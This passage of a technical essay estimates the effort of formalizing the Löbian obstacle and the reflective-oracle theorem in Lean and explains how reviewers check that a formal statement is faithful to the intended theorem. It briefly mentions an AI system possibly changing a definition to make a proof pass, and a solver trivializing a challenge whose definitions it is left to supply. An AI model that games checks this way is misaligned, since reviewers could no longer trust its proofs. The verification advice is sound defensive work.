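| The cube version of Brouwer's theorem, from products of simplices | 50–150 |
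| The functions gₙ and their continuity | 150–300 |
| The convergent subsequence and the equations in the limit | 150–300 |
| Bounds on eval and the two reflection conditions | 100–200 |
| Both parts of the theorem, the original version and the liar test | 70–200 |
| Total | 600–1,300 |

At the assumed rates, this takes 2 to 9 weeks. If Lyu and Li's repository were unusable and no other proof of Brouwer's theorem were available, the formalizer would also have to write the 3,000 to 5,000 lines from the porting estimate.

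The other estimates use the same method with less detail. Where no published development is close enough, the item is compared with another item in the table.

| Item | Comparison | Adjustment | Lines | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional obstacle | Löb's theorem in 18 lines of Lean, or about 100 of Isabelle | Add actions, the goal and the criterion | 150–400 | 1–3 |
| Obstacle for PA | Foundation's short corollary for PA | Add coded actions and the rule for instances | 200–600 | 1–4 |
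| Child's criterion alone isn't enough for approval | Bailitis's 2,450 lines | Predicate exists, but T has new symbols and a self-referential axiom | 1,000–2,500 | 3–17 |
| Oracle theorem | Lyu and Li's 4,768 lines | Import Brouwer's theorem | 600–1,300 | 2–9 |
| Nash equilibria, with states | Oracle theorem | Reuse its definitions, add utilities | 300–800 | 1–5 |
| Programs that contain each other's code | Mathlib's recursion theorem | Add coins and oracle calls to the language | 1,000–3,000 | 3–20 |
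| Limit-computable oracle | The item on programs | Add the search and prove it computable | 1,500–4,000 | 5–27 |
| Tiling with expected utility | Conditional obstacle | Add conditional expectations | 300–800 | 1–5 |
| Descending trust | Obstacle for PA | Add reflection axioms | 300–1,000 | 1–7 |
| Parametric polymorphism | The item on the child's criterion | Add κ and its axioms | 1,000–3,000 | 3–20 |

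The core (the conditional obstacle, its version for PA and the oracle theorem) comes to 950 to 2,300 lines and 3 to 15 weeks. The whole list comes to about 6,000 to 17,000 lines and five months to more than two years. Each range runs from the sum of the low estimates to the sum of the high ones, so the true totals are probably nearer the middle.

The limit-computable oracle is the least certain item. On paper, one can describe the search and say that a program could carry it out, but in Mathlib the formalizer has to prove that the search is computable by building it from functions already known to be computable. The closest Lean project, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, still has gaps in this area.

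These figures also depend heavily on Foundation. Bailitis's 2,450 lines didn't include D3 or the coding of lists in pure arithmetic, so building a full provability predicate for PA in another system might take 5,000 to 15,000 lines, or four months to two years. That added work is larger than the entire core in Lean, so it matters more than any preference for one proof assistant.

### What AI provers changed in 2026

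Before 2026, ambitious formalizations took months or years. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers spent about eighteen months formalizing a theorem for the mathematician Peter Scholze, and the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The Fermat project's funding ends in September 2029, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the project, wrote in the slides for an April 2026 talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, that automatic formalization might help "further along the line".

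Four months later, Claude formalized the whole theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026), dozens of Claude agents working in parallel produced 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They used about six billion output tokens, the units of text a language model generates. A longer account, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that people set some priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents had a published proof to follow, and they adapted 106 files from earlier projects, including Buzzard's.

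The Fermat project's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the work and stopped coordinating effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof and shows which statements still need proofs. Tianyi Peng, who started the project at Anthropic, also leads the Columbia University group that built Prove2Me, so the praise for the platform isn't independent.

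The agents were also bad at estimating how long their own work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed "1–3 weeks" for the rest of an argument by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. The night before, one agent had noticed that a lemma marked as a few days' work depended on a theorem by Kenneth Ribet, which the plan listed as months of work. They finished the entire proof a week later.

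Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026) called the formalization "a major milestone in mathematics". According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said it tells us nothing about mathematics, though it does show what formalization can now do. Buzzard's point is the relevant one for estimating the effort here, because the oracle theorem and the Löbian obstacle also already have proofs on paper.

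The lean-eval results are further evidence. The benchmark's organizers hoped that publicly available models would be unable to solve most of its problems at launch, and they usually dropped a problem if Harmonic's Aristotle could solve it in a single query. The 264 problems that lean-eval lists as solved by Axiom Prover include the Feit–Thompson theorem (every finite group of odd order is solvable), whose proof on paper is famously long.

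In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days. Saitou and Noguchi's three weeks of work with Claude is probably the best comparison for the Löbian obstacle, because it was also about provability in arithmetic and used the same library.

### Why proof writing may no longer be the bottleneck

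The oracle theorem uses standard analysis, and Route C divides its proof into short steps. No part of the proof is as hard as the theorems that AI systems have already formalized. The Löbian obstacle is even easier to formalize once Foundation is in place.

The formalization should also take little computation. The Fermat project used about 460 output tokens per line. At that rate, 2,300 lines would take about one million tokens. This estimate is rough because the Fermat code contains about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate, and a small project has a different share of failed attempts. But even ten times as many tokens would be less than 1% of what the Fermat project used.

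Coordination should also be easier. Chen and colleagues mention a single coding agent that formalized point-set topology in about 130,000 lines, so a core of 2,300 lines shouldn't need dozens of agents or a platform to track them. Some of the longer items, such as the limit-computable oracle, consist largely of routine proofs that certain functions are computable. Saitou and Noguchi found AI most useful for this kind of routine work, where a person can say which induction to use and the system goes through all the cases.

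### Why definitions, review and maintenance still take time

Fermat's Last Theorem was unusually easy to specify because its statement takes one line and Mathlib already had a version to compare it with. If the final statement is right and the proof is valid, nobody has to check whether the agents' definitions of modular forms match the textbook ones. But the statement of the oracle theorem includes new definitions of a machine, an oracle call and the probability of returning 1. Mathlib has no official version of these, and a mistake in any of them could mean that the proof establishes a different theorem.

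Such mistakes are common in AI-written formalizations. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Bourigault and others in which only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the intended mathematics. The audit used an automated judge, and such judges make mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain. But Lean will accept a statement's proof even if the statement leaves out a hypothesis or is trivially true.

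Saitou and Noguchi had this problem when they used an AI system to formalize the result that PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem, which is about sequences of numbers that grow enormously before they reach 0. The generated proofs have no gaps or extra axioms, but they don't count the experiment among their results because they are still checking its definitions and statements by hand. The Löbian obstacle needs similar care, since it's also about what PA can't prove.

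The larger a formal proof gets, the longer later changes take. When someone edits a Lean file, Lean recompiles every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Chen and colleagues report that this became the main bottleneck for large groups of agents working in one repository. Anthropic says that the Fermat proof isn't yet in a form that Mathlib, Lean's library, would accept. Buzzard still has work to do because he also promised his funder pull requests to Mathlib, according to a post of his quoted on Hacker News (2026).

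A small project has a milder version of this problem. AI-written proofs tend to be longer than necessary, so the 2,300 lines could become 5,000 or more. That's still manageable, but there would be more code that a new version of Mathlib could break. An AI system may be able to repair it, though someone has to run the system and check that it hasn't changed a definition to make the proof pass.

### An estimate with AI assistance

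The case for a new bottleneck seems right for these two results, since their proofs are easy by current standards and their definitions are new. With a strong AI prover, a reasonable estimate for the core is 1 to 4 weeks instead of 3 to 15. This estimate starts from Saitou and Noguchi's three-week project, which produced a harder theorem and a reorganized library. The core's smaller size lowers the estimate, but its new definitions of agents and oracles raise it. Writing the proofs might take a few days of that time.

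For the whole list, a similar adjustment suggests two to six months. This figure is less certain than the one for the core because the definitions of the later items are less settled. Several tiling constructions don't yet have an agreed formal version, and a prover can't determine which version is right.

This changes how to organize the work, though not its order. A person should first write the definitions and main statements, along with small tests such as the liar machine, and have someone else read them. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labor for Prove2Me, where people approve the goal, its definitions and the main intermediate lemmas before agents prove anything. For the oracle theorem, suitable lemmas would be the cube version of Brouwer's theorem, the equations in the limit and the bounds on eval.

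Prove2Me is meant for individual papers as well as textbooks, so the oracle theorem would qualify as a project. Tau Ceti, the AI-written library built on Mathlib, is a better place for Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem. According to Chen and colleagues, Tau Ceti excludes results from recent research papers and requires new work to connect to material already in either library.

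## Checking that a finished formalization proves the intended theorem

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement expresses the theorem in the paper, so a person has to. The reviewer first looks for gaps and added axioms, since this takes the least effort. The reviewer then reads every definition, proves small lemmas that should follow from the definitions, and applies the theorem to an actual machine model or theory.

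### Gaps and added axioms

In Lean, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. The editor puts check marks next to a theorem whose own proof is complete, but The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that they appear even when a lemma used in the proof contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof depends on, including those used by its lemmas. For a finished proof, it should list at most Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The entry `sorryAx` means that the proof or one of its lemmas is unfinished. Any other entry means that someone added an axiom or that Lean ran a calculation as compiled code, outside the kernel.

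Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. In Isabelle, `thm_oracles` finds skipped proofs, and Agda's `--safe` flag rejects files with postulates.

These commands don't list a theorem's hypotheses. `#print axioms` shows D1, D2 and D3 if the file declares them as axioms, but not if they are hypotheses, as in the conditional version of Löb's theorem. Hypotheses can also come from a `variable` line far above the theorem, so printing the full statement with `#check` is worthwhile.

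The manual recommends a stricter tool, comparator, for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-written proofs and deliberately misleading ones.

### How comparator works

Comparator takes two files. The challenge file contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the solution file contains the same statement with a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool does the following:

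1. It builds both files in a sandbox, so that code in the solution can't tamper with the challenge or the computer.
2. It exports the compiled results and checks that everything the statement refers to is the same in both files. A solver therefore can't replace "reflective" with an easier property.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the solution through Lean's kernel again and, optionally, through Nanoda, the independent checker.

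The lean-eval benchmark always requires both checkers, according to Reservoir. Solvers write their proofs in a separate file, and a fixed file connects those proofs to the challenge.

Comparator does not check whether the challenge is right, so if the challenge defines a reflective oracle incorrectly, comparator will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. It can also reject good proofs. Jason Rute noted on Lean's Zulip forum in November 2025 that tools of this kind sometimes fail a solution over tiny differences in syntax.

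A challenge may also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which is risky. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge to define a proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define the proposition as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. The same trick works for the Löbian obstacle if the challenge lets the solver define □ and requires only D1 to D3, because the solver can let □φ be a trivially true sentence. The challenge should therefore define □ in full.

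Another post on the forum points out that one can write the challenge file after finishing the proof. Reviewers then have a short file with only the statement and its definitions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Palomar, the registry of Lean-verified results, combines comparator with a separate check in which an AI model compares the formal claim with an informal description.

### Reading the definitions

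The reviewer has to read every definition the statement uses, including those from Mathlib, because Mathlib assigns values to expressions that are undefined in ordinary mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that formalized the claim that a non-empty set of real matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. In Mathlib, the inverse of a non-invertible matrix is 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the hypotheses but doesn't contain the identity, so the formal statement is false.

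Infinite sums can cause the same problem in the oracle theorem. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to any infinite sum that doesn't converge, so anyone who defines the probability that M returns 1 as an infinite sum should also prove that the sum converges.

It is best to read the statements before trying to prove them. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that survived several rounds of AI self-review. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. If a proof stays unfinished for a long time, the statement may therefore be false. The misprinted bound on eval in the reflective-oracle paper, which fails at T = 0, could easily cause the same problem.

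### Sanity lemmas and actual instances

A sanity lemma is a known fact that should follow from the definitions if they are right. Some should be negative, for example that a particular oracle is not reflective. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which describes formalizing a logic textbook, reviewers tested statements by trying to prove them or to compile a counterexample. They also kept a checklist of 13 kinds of mistranslation that had occurred.

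Contradictory hypotheses are harder to notice, because each one may look right by itself. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. An AI judge found the statement's translation back into English faithful, even though two of the hypotheses contradicted each other. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with an arbitrary proposition and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, the hypotheses are probably contradictory. This test is quick, but it misses contradictions that the proof doesn't use. The reliable check is to supply objects that satisfy every hypothesis.

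A definition can also be impossible to satisfy, so that a theorem about it applies to nothing. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) discusses this risk for its geometric definitions. As a test, GPT-6 Astra spent several hours trying to prove a result stronger than anyone thought reachable, or to find a counterexample to one of the results the project took from the literature. For the two theorems here, one could ask an AI system to prove that PA proves its own consistency, or that a reflective oracle answers the liar machine with certainty, and a proof of either would mean that a definition is wrong.

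### Errors about provability

A theorem that assumes D1 to D3 doesn't apply to PA until someone supplies a predicate that meets them. Applying the theorem to PA shows whether any hypotheses remain. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports such a gap. GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days formalizing the paper in Lean, and a comparison with the manuscript then showed that two branches of the main theorem still depended on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions.

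Choosing the wrong predicate is a subtler mistake. J. Barkley Rosser's provability predicate, written □ᴿ here, is the best-known example. The sentence □ᴿφ means:

some y codes a proof of φ, and no z ≤ y codes a proof of ¬φ.

If PA is consistent, it never proves both φ and ¬φ, so the second half of the definition of □ᴿ makes no difference, and □ᴿφ is true exactly when PA proves φ. □ᴿ therefore passes a check that depends only on which sentences it is true of, as does the predicate Prov′, which leaves out the code of 0 = 1.

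However, PA proves the consistency statement ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1), as Kurahashi (2019) explains in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*. PA refutes 0 = 1, so let k be the code of a proof of ¬(0 = 1). If □ᴿ(0 = 1) were true, some number smaller than k would code a proof of 0 = 1. PA can prove, case by case, that no such number does.

PA therefore proves □ᴿ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 without proving 0 = 1, so Löb's theorem fails for □ᴿ. The same argument works for every φ that PA refutes, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise for any such φ.

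The obstacle remains for some claims. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence σ for which PA proves σ ↔ ¬□ᴿσ. Suppose PA proved □ᴿσ → σ. Then □ᴿσ would imply its own negation, so PA would prove ¬□ᴿσ, and hence σ. By D1 it would also prove □ᴿσ, so PA would be inconsistent.

The corollary that PA fails to prove □σ → σ for some σ is true for both the usual provability predicate and Rosser's, so proving it doesn't show that the formalization uses the right one. A better check is to prove that PA doesn't prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is true for the usual predicate and false for Rosser's. This check also exposes a formalization that confuses PA's proofs with Lean's, since Lean can prove that PA is sound.

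Proving both D2 and D3 also rules out □ᴿ, since Kurahashi notes that no Rosser predicate satisfies both. Proving D1 and only one of them isn't enough, because some Rosser predicates satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3.

A reviewer should also read the formula that defines the axioms as carefully as the definition of a proof. Solomon Feferman found a formula that is true of exactly the axioms of PA, yet PA proves the consistency statement built from it. The corresponding provability predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3.

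### Errors about oracles

The original version of the oracle theorem covers only queries about machines that halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1. If the formal definition of a query is too strict, there may be no queries. For example, a formalizer might write "for every T, M halts within T steps with probability 1", which no machine satisfies at T = 0. Every oracle would then count as reflective, and the theorem would be trivial.

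The liar machine exposes this mistake. With the `Step` type from earlier, the test might look like this in Lean, where `O.prob` is the probability that the oracle answers 1:

```lean
inductive Liar | m | n0 | n1

def liarStep : Liar → Step Liar
  | .m  => .ask .m (1/2) .n0 .n1
  | .n0 => .halt (some true)
  | .n1 => .halt (some false)

theorem liar_half (O : Oracle Liar) (h : Reflective liarStep O) :
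    O.prob .m (1/2) = 1/2
```

This lemma is false if there are no queries, because an oracle that always answers 0 then also counts as reflective. It also fails if the file reverses the meaning of the oracle's answers, because the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 are then all consistent.

A formalization also needs a test that repeated oracle calls are independent, because the liar machine calls the oracle only once per run. The calls won't be independent if a formalizer models the oracle as a random table of answers drawn once before the run. Let N be a machine that calls the oracle on the liar machine M twice, both times with threshold 1/2, and returns 1 if both answers are 1 and 0 otherwise. With independent calls, N returns 1 with probability 1/4. With a table drawn in advance, the two answers always match, so the probability is 1/2. A correct formalization should therefore prove that a reflective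 oracle answers 0 on the pair (N, 0.3).

Independence matters most for the results about games. Without it, two players running the same program would always choose the same action, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium randomize independently.

### Using the Kakutani statement

The Kakutani statement from lean-eval assumes that F is upper hemicontinuous on all of ℝᵈ, although its other conditions concern only points of K. A formalizer whose correspondence is defined only on K has to extend it, and some extensions violate this hypothesis. For example, let K = [0, 1], with F(x) = {1 − x} on K and F(x) = {0} elsewhere. F isn't upper hemicontinuous at 0, because F(0) = {1} but F(x) = {0} for every x < 0. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, even though 1/2 is a fixed point.

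A safe extension is G(x) = F(π(x)), where π maps each point of ℝᵈ to the nearest point of K. Since K is closed and convex, π is continuous, so G is upper hemicontinuous on ℝᵈ if F is upper hemicontinuous on K. The theorem gives a point x in K with x ∈ G(x), and then x ∈ F(x) because π(x) = x on K. For a cube, π clamps each coordinate to [0, 1]. Unlike the extension by empty sets, G has non-empty values everywhere, which matters if a library's definition of upper hemicontinuity requires them.

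A theorem's name isn't enough to identify it. A search of Mathlib finds the Riesz-Markov-Kakutani theorem, which represents certain linear functionals on continuous functions as integrals with respect to measures. If a comment in an AI-written proof cites "Kakutani's theorem from Mathlib", the reviewer should look up what that theorem states.

### How often machine-written statements are wrong

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a widely used benchmark of 488 competition problems, each with an informal and a Lean version. The two versions differed for more than half of the problems, and 16 of the Lean statements were unprovable. For the same paper, human reviewers checked the output of Herald, a system that translates mathematics into Lean. They accepted about 66% of its translations, whereas an automated judge had accepted about 97%.

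Zhang and colleagues asked eight AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into formal language. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The best system, an agent based on GPT-5.2, produced 198 translations that compiled, but the judges accepted only 131. Three human reviewers examined the other 67, and a majority confirmed that 54 were wrong. So at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong.

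Compiler feedback helped GPT-5.2 produce more translations that compiled, but many of the additional ones were wrong. Without tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges rejected 9. With compiler feedback, 203 compiled and the judges rejected 76.

Newer models do much better on the same statements. About 95% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled. GPT-5.2, as the only judge, rejected 54 of them, but two AI models reviewed those rejections and found real errors in only 4. The result may be too favorable, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations and the translating models may have seen the textbooks in training.

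New definitions are a harder test than single textbook statements, and they matter more for the oracle theorem. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on material from 103 graduate textbooks. The best results were 16.7% correct for definitions, 9.8% for statements, and 2.6% for the items that depended on the longest chains of other definitions. The systems were weaker than current ones, and an AI judge did the grading. Items from books on logic and set theory had much shorter chains than average, which is encouraging for formalizing the Löbian obstacle.

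AI reviewers still miss many errors. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had experts mark every mismatch in 460 pairs of informal and formal statements, and 296 pairs had at least one. They tested eight AI models on finding these mismatches, giving them the relevant definitions and context. GPT-6 Astra, the best at locating mismatches, found all of them in only 34.3% of the faulty pairs, and in 4.5% of the pairs with two or more. Fixing a mistake found by an AI reviewer may therefore leave others in place.

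People make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements that people wrote and reviewed by hand. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations, and assumptions missing from 7 of the original papers. It therefore makes sense for both a person and an AI system to review the definitions for the oracle theorem and the obstacle, and to review them again whenever one changes.
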